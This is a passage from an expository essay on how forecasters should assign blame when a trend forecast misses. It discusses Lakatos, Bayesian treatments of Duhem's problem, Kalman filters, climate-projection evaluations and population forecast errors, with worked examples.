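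Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that a programme has a hard core of claims that its members decide not to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. For a trend forecaster, steady growth would be the hard core, and the level, slope value and metric would belong to the belt. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts facts that the previous one did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its members only adjust the belt to fit results they already have.

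Elie Zahar, who developed Lakatos's approach, distinguished three ways in which a change can be ad hoc. All three can occur after the reading of 283.

| Why the change is ad hoc | Example |
|---|---|
| It has no new testable consequences | "Some unknown disturbance lowered the reading" |
| It has new consequences, but no one has confirmed any of them | "The starting value was 71", although no one has found an error in the records |
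| It does not fit the basic idea of the programme | A forecaster who attributes growth to steady investment assumes a slower rate for one year in which investment did not change |

Vulcan was ad hoc only because no one confirmed it. A change that is ad hoc in this sense can lose the label when new evidence arrives, even if its content stays the same. When chemists discovered argon, it had no place in Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, and they added a column for it. Douglas and Magnus say that this would have looked like a mere rescue if it had not led to successful predictions of neon and other gases. In their view, a change made to fit known evidence needs support from successful new predictions.

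### How long to wait

Lakatos did not say how long scientists may continue with a degenerating programme. Paul Feyerabend objected to this in "Consolations for the Specialist", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). A degenerating programme may recover, so scientists have a reason to wait, and they will still have that reason later. Without a deadline, Lakatos's standards forbid nothing, but a deadline would condemn some programmes that would have recovered after it, which is the mistake he criticized in Popper.

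Lakatos accepted that he had no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He replied that his standards were for judging a programme's record, not for deciding what scientists should work on. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme but must admit its poor record, and editors and funders may refuse to support it. Alan Musgrave suggested that the standards could guide a scientific community without binding its members, so that most resources would go to the progressive programme while a few people continued with the degenerating one.

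These replies work better for a laboratory than for someone who has to use a forecast. A government that plans its spending around a growth rate needs to know when to change that rate, because it cannot base most of its budget on one rate while a few officials explore another.

Forecasters can often set a non-arbitrary deadline by calculating how long it would take to detect a wrong slope. In the running example with independent noise, 27 monthly readings gave a 90% chance of detecting it. A forecaster who blames the level can therefore promise to give up the slope if the next 27 readings fit the slower rate better. This only partly answers Feyerabend, because the choice of 90% is a convention. If shocks accumulate, the deadline is about 21 years away, and few forecasters would accept it.

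### Why fitting a known miss earns less credit

If a forecaster uses the reading of 283 to calculate a doubling time of 16 months, the revised line will pass through 283 exactly. John Worrall's account of evidence explains why this fit is weak support for the theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of his view, evidence needed to set a free parameter supports the resulting version of a theory only if the theory's core has separate support. The reading therefore supports a 16-month doubling time only on the assumption that growth is steady, and it is no evidence for that assumption. A reading close to 800 at month 48 would support both the doubling time and steady growth.

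Forming a hypothesis to fit known data, which is called accommodation, can be legitimate. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the example of a woman who measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her hypothesis is sound even though she formed it to fit the reading. They suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. An overfitted curve matches past readings closely but predicts new ones badly.

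They measure the risk with the Akaike Information Criterion, a formula for estimating how well a model will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose the noise in the running example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings. Apart from a constant common to all the models, a miss of e doublings then lowers the log probability by e²/(2 × 0.25²), so the miss of half a doubling at month 24 lowers it by 2 units.

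| Response to the reading of 283 | Fit | Parameters adjusted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the forecast | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Choose a new starting value | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Choose a new doubling time | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Add a slope break, choosing its date and the new rate | 0 | 2 | −2 |

One reading is too few for a serious use of the method, but the example shows how the penalty works. Adjusting only the level or only the slope improves the score slightly, by the same amount in each case. The break fits perfectly but scores no better than the original forecast. Even that score is probably too generous, because the formula counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, and Christiano's simulations showed how easily a search over dates finds breaks that do not exist.

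Hitchcock and Sober think it does not matter who predicted the data and who fitted it if everyone can see the models and calculate their scores. A successful prediction is informative when outsiders do not know how a forecaster arrived at a model. Someone who publishes one revised trend may have tried twenty, and success on new data is some assurance against that.

Douglas and Magnus add that the formula depends on how one counts parameters. A modeller can make a complicated curve look simple by fixing the values of all but one of its coefficients. A forecaster can do the same by presenting "growth slows after month 12" as part of the theory when the date came from the data. No formula can detect this, which is another reason to ask for new predictions.

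### Climate projections with the inputs measured separately

Forecasters can rarely measure the assumption they blame, but climate scientists have been able to. A projection of global warming combines a model of how the climate responds with an assumption about future "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. If the world warms less than projected, the model may overstate the response, or the modellers may have assumed too much forcing.

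Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), separated the two errors in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected rate of warming with observations up to 2017, or up to the end of the projection if that came earlier. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as an "implied transient climate response":

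implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in human-caused forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. If warming is proportional to forcing, a projection that assumed too much forcing also overstated warming by the same factor, so the ratio of warming to forcing is unaffected. To estimate the observed ratio, Hausfather and colleagues combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of past forcing. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the projected and observed ratios included zero.

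Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed rate of warming, and 14 were consistent after the adjustment for forcing. The adjustment made five projections consistent and one, by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, inconsistent.

The best-known projections in the set are three scenarios that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. In the table, a skill score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change.

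| Hansen's scenario | Assumed forcing | Result before adjustment | Result after adjustment | Skill before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high emissions | Grew 97% faster than observed | Too warm | Consistent | 0.38, 0.81 |
| B, "most plausible" | Grew 27% faster than observed | Too warm | Consistent | 0.48, 0.79 |
| C, drastic cuts | Roughly constant after 2000 | Too cool | Response too high | 0.66, 0.28 |

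Scenario B overstated the warming by about 54% and the forcing by 27%. If warming is proportional to forcing, the forcing error alone would make the projected warming 27% too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, so the wrong input explains much of the miss but not all of it. The remainder is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Part of it may arise because the modelled figures use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans. Hausfather and colleagues say this difference makes modelled trends look about 7% too high.

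Blaming the assumed forcing is reasonable here because Hansen's team stated its assumptions in 1988 and others could later check them against estimates of actual forcing. The team had also described Scenario B as perhaps the most plausible, so no one had to choose a scenario after seeing the outcome.

The rise from ten to 14 consistent projections is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five projections that became consistent had assumed forcings within the range of the observational estimates, so the evidence that their inputs were wrong is weak. The adjustment also adds uncertainty about past forcing, which makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Average skill was 0.69 before and after the adjustment. Of the 17 scores, eight rose, eight fell and one stayed the same.

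The study is more credible because Hausfather and colleagues applied the same adjustment to projections that had come true, and some of those scores fell. Several models from the 1970s projected about the right warming because two errors cancelled out. They left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and ignored the time it takes to warm the oceans, which made the response too strong. Mitchell's projection had a skill of 0.91 before the adjustment and 0.41 after it. On the blog RealClimate (2019), the researchers described the accuracy of the best early projection, published by J. S. Sawyer in 1972, as "somewhat fortuitous".

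Hausfather and colleagues had to explain why their adjustment gave a high value for the model's response in Scenario C. All three scenarios came from one model, so the response should have been much the same in each. They attribute the high value to their method's assumption that warming keeps pace with forcing. The oceans warm slowly, so temperatures can go on rising for years after forcing levels off. This explanation has an independent physical basis, and it implies that other scenarios with flat forcing should show the same distortion.

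The adjustment can also remove errors other than wrong guesses about human behaviour. McKitrick (2020) points out that a submodel converts emissions into gas concentrations and then into forcing. Emission forecasts come from outside climate science, but a mistake in that conversion would be a scientific error, and an analyst who corrects for total forcing removes both kinds. Whatever the cause, the forecast was still too high for someone who used Scenario B to plan for a particular temperature.

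### Four tests of a revision

These arguments support four tests for a forecaster who blames an assumption and keeps the theory. None of the authors proposes all four together.

| Test | What it requires after the reading of 283 | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence for the blamed part | A corrected record of the starting value, or a dated fault in the instrument | Bernard, as Duhem reports him; Popper |
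| A new risky prediction | A figure for a later date that could easily prove wrong, such as 1,131 at month 48 | Popper; Lakatos; Zahar; Douglas and Magnus |
| The same treatment of hits and misses | The same checks on forecasts that came true | Bernard and Duhem, on impartiality; Hausfather and colleagues, by example |
| A limit on repeated use | A deadline, or a maximum number of repairs, chosen in advance | Duhem, on continual repairs; Lakatos, on degeneration; Hitchcock and Sober, through the penalty on parameters |

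Independent evidence has to account for the size of the miss as well as its direction. If an archive shows that the starting value was 90 instead of 100, the forecast for month 24 falls from 400 to 360, and most of the gap between 400 and 283 remains. The evidence may also be open to dispute. During the 1919 solar eclipse, astronomers tested Einstein's theory by photographing stars near the Sun, and one set of images from Sobral in Brazil disagreed with his prediction. They rejected it because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo regards this as a sound use of evidence against an instrument, while Robert Hudson argues that there were legitimate reasons to doubt that the images were unreliable.

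A risky prediction must also distinguish the revision from other explanations for the miss. A reading of 1,131 at month 48 would be evidence against a slope error, but it would not show whether the starting value was wrong or the metric had changed.

Forecasters who check their data only after a miss will bias their record. Suppose starting values are too high as often as they are too low. Some of these errors cause misses, while others offset a wrong slope and produce hits. If the forecaster corrects only the errors that cause misses, the record will make the slope look better than it is. Duhem similarly warned that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own systems and too severe towards those of others.

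A forecaster can reasonably blame the level, or claim to have been wrong only about timing, after a single miss, but a fifth consecutive miss in the same direction is evidence that the slope is wrong. If the slope is right and only independent, symmetric shocks to the level cause the misses, each re-based forecast is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that five successive, non-overlapping forecasts are all too high is then 1 in 32.

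## Dividing the blame by probability

A forecaster can divide the blame for a miss among several assumptions. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, answer Duhem's problem this way. They give each assumption a probability before the failed prediction (the prior), then use Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability it should have afterwards (the posterior). The assumptions whose probability falls furthest get most of the blame.

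### The moon and the tides

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returns to an example he first published in 1979. Astronomers had found that the moon's motion was very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the observed rate from Newton's theory, which his colleagues considered a triumph. Adams, who had also predicted Neptune's position, later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected figure did not match the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar disturbances were too small to matter.

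To see whether this was rational, Dorling guesses what a typical astronomer believed before the mismatch was discovered. He gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, and treats the two as independent. He then needs the probability of the observation for each combination of the two being true or false. If both are true, the observation cannot occur. If the auxiliary is false, some disturbance could account for the observation, whichever theory of gravitation is right. If the auxiliary is true and Newton's theory is false, a rival theory has to explain the observation. Dorling estimates that only about 2% of the rivals, weighted by their plausibility, could do so. Only the ratios between these probabilities affect the result, so the table sets the largest to 1.

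| Combination | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

Each posterior is the product divided by the sum of the products. The theory's probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls from 0.6 to 0.003. If Laplace's calculation had been correct, the same priors would have raised the theory's probability to 0.996, according to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach. Astronomers could therefore consistently count the apparent success in the theory's favor while barely counting the failure against it.

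Dorling once thought it mattered a great deal to the theory's survival that it started out more probable than the auxiliary, but further calculations changed his mind. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07, so the auxiliary still takes the blame. The 2% figure matters most. If every rival could explain the observation, the original priors would lead to 0.78 for the theory and 0.13 for the auxiliary.

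Dorling thinks that theories in the social sciences rarely have this protection. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories implied they would, so the failure badly damaged Marx's theory. A trend forecaster is in a similar position if others had already forecast slower growth.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach made Dorling's approach better known in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). They applied it to William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout blamed the measurements. Howson and Urbach assigned prior probabilities of 0.9 to his hypothesis and 0.6 to the accuracy of the measurements. The mismatch lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. With a prior of 0.7 for the hypothesis, the results were 0.65 and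 0.21, so the mismatch still lowered confidence in the measurements much more than confidence in the hypothesis.

However, Prout was wrong, and the calculation shows at most that he was reasonable given his beliefs. *The Duhem Problem* questions whether many chemists shared those beliefs. A prior of 0.9 may describe the beliefs of his supporters in England, but chemists on the Continent were always sceptical.

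### A general formula and its limits

Michael Strevens (2001) proposed a formula that needs only priors. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, restates it for a theory h, an auxiliary a and data d that contradict the two together:

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Here P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary if the theory is true. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − P(a | h), the probability that the auxiliary is false if the theory is true. With Dorling's priors, one failure lowers the odds from 9 to 3.6, a probability of 0.78. After three failures, each with a new auxiliary of probability 0.6, the theory's probability falls to 0.37.

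Dorling's own calculation lowers the theory's probability far less. Each failure divides the odds by only 1.03, so it would take 75 failures of the same kind to bring the probability below one half. The results differ because Strevens assumes that the data affect the theory only by refuting its combination with the auxiliary, whereas in Dorling's example the data also count against most of the theory's rivals.

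Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman (2005) argued that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. It requires the data to be just as probable if the theory is false as they are if the theory is true and the auxiliary false. In Dorling's table, the two relative probabilities are 0.41 and 1. Strevens defends the formula as isolating the part of the data's effect that comes from refuting the combination. Gershman thinks exceptions are probably rare, but they should be common in forecasting, because a competing forecast usually gives a different probability for the same reading.

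Gershman, a psychologist, uses the formula to explain how people can rationally keep a belief through repeated failures. They need a strong prior for the belief and a supply of alternative auxiliaries that would make the unexpected data almost certain. A forecaster who can always think of a disturbance of exactly the right size meets the second condition and can hold on to a trend for a long time without wishful thinking.

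### Dividing a numerical miss

The level and slope of a trend are numbers, so the forecaster has to say how large an error in each would be unsurprising. Suppose that, before the miss, the level error has variance A, the yearly slope error has variance B and the noise has variance N. All three are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. The miss at a horizon of h years is the level error plus h times the slope error plus the noise, so its variance is A + h²B + N. The best estimate divides the miss in the same proportions:

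level : slope : noise = A : h²B : N

The largest share of the blame goes to the source most likely to have caused a large error. In the running example, the miss is −0.5 doublings at h = 2. Let A and B both be 0.04 and N be 0.01, so the standard deviations are 0.2 doublings for the level, 0.2 doublings per year for the slope and 0.1 doublings for the noise.

| Horizon | Variance from level, slope and noise | Share of level | Share of slope | Share of noise |
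|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 24 months | 0.04, 0.16, 0.01 | 19% | 76% | 5% |

At 24 months, the slope's share of the miss is 0.38 doublings, or 0.19 per year. Estimated growth falls from 1 doubling per year to 0.81, and the doubling time rises from 12 months to about 14.8. The estimated starting value falls from 100 to 94. The new forecast for month 48 is 883, compared with 1,131 if the forecaster blames only the level and 800 if they blame only the slope.

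Forecasters learn mainly about the level from early misses and about the slope from late ones. A reading at month 6 reduces the standard deviation of the level error from 0.20 to 0.12 but that of the slope error only to 0.18. A reading at month 24 reduces the standard deviation of the level error only to 0.18 but that of the slope error to 0.10.

A large early miss can still change the slope a good deal. A shortfall of half a doubling at month 6 would be two standard deviations from the forecast. The forecaster would attribute only a sixth of it to the slope, but that sixth would have built up in half a year, so the estimated doubling time would rise to 14.4 months.

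### Filters that divide every miss

With regular readings, a forecaster can automate the division. The local linear trend model allows both the level and the slope to drift:

reading = level + noise

new level = old level + old slope + level shock

new slope = old slope + slope shock

The Kalman filter, a general method of updating estimates as data arrive, tracks the variances of the level and slope errors and how the two errors move together. Between readings, it increases the variances to allow for new shocks. When a reading arrives, it uses the variances to divide the miss between level and slope.

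The filter revises the current level, whereas the calculation above revised the level at the origin. By month 24, an error in the slope has also made the current level wrong, so the filter's correction to the current level includes both shares, or 95% of the miss. The estimate for that month falls from 400 to 288, close to the reading of 283. The slope changes by 0.19 per year, as before.

If the variances of the noise and shocks stay constant, the filter's weights settle down and it becomes Holt's method. Holt's smoothing weights, α for the level and β for the slope, then correspond to particular beliefs about the shocks:

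level-shock variance / noise variance = (α² + α²β − 2αβ)/(1 − α)

slope-shock variance / noise variance = α²β²/(1 − α)

For example, a forecaster who sets α to 0.5 and β to 0.2 in effect assumes ratios of 0.2 and 0.02. Some settings, such as an α of 0.2 with a β of 0.5, can't be justified this way because they make the first ratio negative, and a ratio of variances cannot be negative.

The two noise models that gave such different waiting times for detecting a wrong slope are both special cases of this one. If neither the level nor the slope receives shocks, the filter fits a straight line by least squares, and each new reading has less influence on the slope than the one before. If only the level receives shocks and the readings are exact, the model is Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift. Choosing the variances therefore means deciding how long shocks last.

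The filter is also designed for many small shocks, and it can misattribute a single large one. Suppose it has been tracking a trend perfectly, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.2, when the quantity drops permanently by half a doubling. The true slope has not changed, but the filter lowers its slope estimate by 0.05 doublings per period after the first reading and by a total of 0.073 after the third, before the estimate starts to recover. When the slope really does change, the filter takes four readings to absorb just over half of the change.

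### Priors chosen after the miss

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) treats Dorling's calculation as a homework exercise in finding probabilities that lead to a known verdict. In the chapter *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo points out that the exercise can also produce the opposite verdict. Swapping only the two priors still leaves most of the blame on the auxiliary, as Dorling found. Also swapping the theory and the auxiliary in the probabilities of the observation reverses the verdict, and the calculation cannot show which beliefs were justified.

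The same is true of trends. Suppose two forecasters choose their priors only after seeing the reading of 283, with N still at 0.01. One wants to blame the level and the other the slope. The quantity doubles every 16 months, and the next readings fall exactly on that path, at 800 in month 48 and 2,263 in month 72.

| Priors | Shares of level and slope in the first miss | Estimated doubling time after month 24 | After month 48 | After month 72 |
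|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.16, B = 0.0025 | 89%, 6% | 12.2 months | 13.3 months | 14.5 months |
| A = 0.01, B = 0.09 | 3%, 95% | 15.7 months | 15.9 months | 16.0 months |

The first miss is about one standard deviation under either set of priors, so it does not count against either forecaster. Later readings bring their forecasts closer together, and this convergence is the usual Bayesian defence of subjective priors. But after six years, the forecaster who trusted the old slope still overestimates the growth rate.

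A forecaster can guard against this by fixing the priors before the miss and basing them on other evidence. The forecaster can estimate A from past revisions of the starting figures, B from the standard error of the fitted slope, and N from the scatter of earlier readings. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) reviewed a range of proposed solutions to the problem and found that most rely on additional information of this kind.

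Mayo would go further and sometimes give no verdict. Dorling's figure of 0.003 means that the auxiliary is almost certainly false. She thinks the discrepancy showed at best that astronomers had too little information to blame Newton's theory, and that they needed separate evidence of tidal friction before blaming the auxiliary. A forecaster who attributes 76% of a miss to the slope should likewise say how uncertain this is. With the original priors, the estimated slope error is −0.19 doublings per year with a standard deviation of 0.10. The estimated level error is −0.10 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is weak evidence that the level was wrong.

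Even carefully chosen priors can mislead if the forecaster wrongly treats the level and slope errors as independent. Forecasters often get both numbers by fitting one line to past readings, and a line that is too steep also tends to end too high. For a long record with independent noise, the correlation between the two errors is about 0.87. If their covariance is C, the proportions become

level : slope : noise = (A + hC) : (h²B + hC) : N

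In the running example, a correlation of 0.87 raises the level's share from 19% to 31% and lowers the slope's from 76% to 66%.

### Explanations missing from the list

The shares of blame add up to 100% even if the true cause is not on the list. Dietrich and Honenberger describe a case from early genetics. In 1905, Lucien Cuénot reported that crossing hybrid yellow mice produced about 2.55 yellow offspring for every one of another colour, whereas Mendel's theory predicted three. Cuénot and Thomas Hunt Morgan each proposed changing a stated part of the theory. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little suggested instead that embryos with two yellow factors died, and the small litters supported this explanation. Geneticists had assumed, without noticing, that all the embryos were equally likely to survive, so no one could have given that assumption a prior.

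For trends, the most important omission is the possibility that there is no stable trend. The division into level, slope and noise assumes that a trend exists, so it can never show otherwise. If the reading at month 24 had been 110 instead of 283, the formula with the original priors would still give a doubling time, in this case 41 months.

A forecaster can add a random walk without drift as a rival model. Suppose this model has a prior probability of 0.1 and implies that the change over two years has a standard deviation of one doubling. The reading of 283 would raise the probability of a trend from 0.9 to 0.97, because growth of one and a half doublings is closer to the trend forecast than to no growth. A reading of 110 would lower the trend's probability to less than 0.01.

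The rival hypothesis has to be this specific. "Something else is going on" gives no probability for a reading of 283 or 110, so we can't apply Bayes's theorem to it without a further guess. Mayo cites the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to give the hypotheses under discussion fairly low priors and leave a fairly high probability for those no one has considered yet. Dorling left only 0.1 for all alternatives to Newton's theory, known and unknown.

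## Correcting the level

A level can be wrong because someone mismeasured the starting figure or because the quantity jumped after the forecast. Better records can correct only the first kind of error.

The most thorough evidence on starting figures comes from population forecasts. Countries count their people only every few years, so demographers often start from an estimate of the current population, and later censuses show how far off it was.

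### Measuring growth without the starting error

Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, wanted to judge forecasts of growth separately from errors in the initial count. He therefore compared average growth rates instead of final populations. If a population goes from P₀ to P_T in T years, its average growth rate is r = ln(P_T/P₀)/T, and Stoto's measure is

Δr = 100 × (projected r − actual r)

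in percentage points per year. The projected rate uses the forecaster's own estimate of the starting population, while the actual rate uses the best later figure.

Suppose a statistical office estimates a country's population at 10 million and projects growth of 1.5% a year, which gives 13.5 million after 20 years. Later censuses show that the country started with 9.5 million. If the population did grow by 1.5% a year, it reaches 12.8 million, so the projection is 5% too high, but Δr is zero because the office had the right growth rate. If the population grew by only 1.2% a year, it reaches 12.1 million, so the projection is 12% too high and Δr is 0.3 percentage points. In natural logarithms, the total error in this second case is 0.111, of which 0.051 comes from the starting population and 0.060 from 20 years of overstated growth.

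Stoto calculated Δr for 21 projections that the US Census Bureau made from starting years between 1945 and 1970. For the 1945 projections, which missed the baby boom, Δr was −0.86 after 5 years, −1.03 after 20 and −0.90 after 30. A nearly constant Δr indicates a slope error, because the gap between the logarithms of the projected and actual populations then grows in proportion to the horizon. For the 1945 projections, this gap grew from 0.04 after 5 years to 0.27 after 30, when the projected population was about 24% below the actual one. A single jump in the population soon after 1945 would have made Δr shrink over time, because the same gap would have been spread over more years.

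The year the Bureau made a projection explained more than 95% of the variance in Δr. Projections from 1945 and 1950 were too low, and all the later ones were too high. Forecasters failed to anticipate the baby boom and then expected it to continue. Stoto uses the term "jump-off error" for the error shared by projections made in the same year. The name is confusing because this is an error in the growth rate, while other demographers use the same term for an error in the starting population.

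### How much of the error comes from the start

Δr leaves out the starting error, so it cannot show how much that error matters. The National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000) estimated this by comparing forecasts by the United Nations, the World Bank and the Census Bureau with the UN's 1998 figures. The starting populations of individual countries were off by about 3% on average. Even the UN's estimate of the 1950 world population changed 17 times in its yearbooks published between 1951 and 1996.

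An appendix to the same study, the National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000), recalculated the errors as if every forecast had started with the correct population. The table shows how this changed the errors and what share of the variation in errors the Council attributes to the starting population.

| Horizon | Average error, ignoring its direction | With the starting population corrected | Share due to the starting population |
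|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8% | 2.4% | At least 60% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 5.0% | About 40% |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 10.4% | About 20% |
| 30 years | 17.2% | 15.6% | About 10% |

Better starting figures would have halved the error at 5 years but hardly changed it at 30. At 30 years, errors in forecasts of fertility, mortality and migration explain more than five times as much of the variation as the starting population does. Fertility accounts for three to four times as much as mortality. Migration matters at least as much as fertility, but its contribution is about the same at every horizon. Forecasters got the direction of net migration wrong in 38% of cases.

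Correcting the starting population made about a third of the individual country projections look worse, because the error in the starting population had partly cancelled an error in forecast growth. An analyst who corrected starting populations only after misses would never find these cases.

Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, divided the same kind of error more finely. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate plus the rate of net migration, so with asterisks for projected values

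ln(P*/P) = (ln P₀* − ln P₀) + t(b* − b) − t(d* − d) + t(m* − m)

where t is the horizon and b, d and m are the average rates of births, deaths and net migration. Each of these rates has a starting level and a slope of its own, and a forecaster can get both wrong. In one of Bulatao's cases, the projected birth rate was 1.4 per thousand too high in the first five years and 1.9 too low in the next five. If the starting error had persisted, it would have made the population 1.4% too large after ten years. The error in the slope took off about 1.65%, and the two together left the population only 0.25% too small.

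Errors in the starting level of a rate offset errors in its slope at least as often as they reinforced them, and considerably more often for migration. Errors in births also tended to offset errors in deaths. An accurate population forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster got either the levels or the slopes right.

Bulatao also added the errors in the starting levels of the three rates to the error in the starting population. Together, these errors made up more than half of all error at horizons of up to 25 years, and half at 30 years. This share is larger than the Council's figure of about 10%, mostly because Bulatao and the Council classify errors differently. A birth rate that starts too high and stays too high is a level error in the birth rate but a slope error in the population.

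### Better starting data and no better forecasts of change

Forecasts can improve as forecasters measure the present more accurately, even if they understand growth no better than before. Khan (2003), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Accuracy of the United Nations’ Population Projections*, found this pattern in six Southeast Asian countries. Khan checked the 1995–2000 rates in UN projections that start from 1975 and 1980. The starting error is the error in the rate for 1975–80, and the change error is the error in the projected change in the rate from 1975–80 to 1995–2000.

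| Average absolute error | Start, 1975 projection | Start, 1980 projection | Change, 1975 projection | Change, 1980 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Births per 1,000 people | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Life expectancy, years | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Every error in the starting level fell, but the errors in the forecast change did not consistently improve. In Thailand, the 1975 projection overstated fertility in the late 1990s by 1.54 children per woman, of which 1.28 came from the starting level. The 1980 projection started at almost exactly the right level and overstated fertility by 0.77. The total error halved, although the error in the forecast decline nearly tripled, from 0.26 to 0.75.

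Khan attributes the gain to better data, but timing probably explains part of it. When the UN prepared the first projections in 1978, its demographers still had to guess part of the rate for 1975–80. By the second set, in 1982, that period had ended. The sample is also small, with two projections for six countries. The National Research Council examined a much larger set of forecasts and found that starting populations had become more accurate, but it found only weak evidence that forecasts at a given horizon had improved since 1970.

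Economists have the same difficulty with current figures. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite older estimates that errors in the current figure caused 20% or 40% of the error in forecasts of US national product one year ahead. In their own data on American hotels and motels, the government first put 1968 sales at $7.3 billion, then revised the figure to $7.6 billion, $7.1 billion, and finally $6.5 billion.

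Tessier and Armstrong tested whether it helps to estimate the current level separately from the future change. They built a model that estimated current sales from company profits, travel, room rates and the speed of aircraft, and averaged its estimate with the government's preliminary figure. For 1965 to 1970, the preliminary figures differed from the final ones by 10.5% on average, and the combined estimates differed by 4.4%. Tessier and Armstrong then forecast later sales from both starting levels, using the same forecasts of change. Starting from the combined estimate instead of the preliminary figure reduced the average error from 15.4% to 11.0% with one method of forecasting change, and from 11.2% to 6.2% with another.

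The experiment isolates the level well because nothing else differs between the forecasts, but it covers only one industry and 28 overlapping forecasts. With the first method, the gain was large at one year (15.9% against 7.2%) but disappeared by the fourth year. Tessier and Armstrong found only one similar earlier study, by Armstrong himself, and advise researchers to remain sceptical.

### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

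The level can also shift after the forecast origin. The table completes Clements and Hendry's list of seven sources of error and gives the usual effect of each.

| Source of error | Usual effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
| Shift in a mean or trend after the origin | Errors in one direction |
| Change in other coefficients after the origin | Often only more scatter |
| Past shifts in a mean or trend that the model leaves out | Errors in one direction |
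| Other faults in the model, such as too few past values | Often only more scatter |
| Faulty data, especially at the origin | Errors in one direction, unless the faults average zero |
| Imprecise estimates of the model's coefficients | Mainly more scatter |
| Unpredictable shocks | More scatter |

A simple model shows why the mean matters so much. Suppose a series tends to return to a mean μ, and a fraction ρ of any deviation survives to the next period:

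next value = μ + ρ × (current value − μ) + shock

If ρ changes to ρ* after the forecaster has estimated the model, the next forecast is off by (ρ* − ρ) × (current value − μ), apart from the shock. The current value is above the mean about as often as below it, so these errors average zero. If instead the mean changes to μ*, the forecast is off by (1 − ρ)(μ* − μ), so the error has the same sign every time.

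Suppose inflation fluctuates around 2% with ρ = 0.5. If ρ rises to 0.8, a forecaster who does not notice will be 0.3 points too low when inflation is at 3% and 0.3 points too high when it is at 1%. If the mean rises to 6% instead, inflation settles around 6%, but the model goes on forecasting 4% because it still uses the old mean of 2%. The forecaster will then be two points too low year after year.

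The distinction between a change in a coefficient and a shift in the mean depends on how the forecaster writes the model. Another form of the same inflation model is 1 + 0.5 × current value. If the coefficient rises to 0.8 while the constant stays at 1, the mean moves from 2% to 5%, which harms the forecasts as much as any other such shift in the mean.

### What an intercept correction costs

Suppose readings scatter independently around a line with standard deviation σ, and the line has just shifted by s. A forecaster who makes no correction has an average squared error of s² + σ² at the next reading. An intercept correction for the whole of the latest error removes the effect of the shift, but it adds the noise of the latest reading to that of the next one, so the average squared error is 2σ². Adding only a fraction c of the latest error gives

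average squared error = (1 − c)²s² + (1 + c²)σ²

A full correction therefore reduces the average squared error if the shift is larger than σ. If there was no shift, it doubles that error. The table gives the typical size of the next error (the square root of the average squared error) for readings with a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings.

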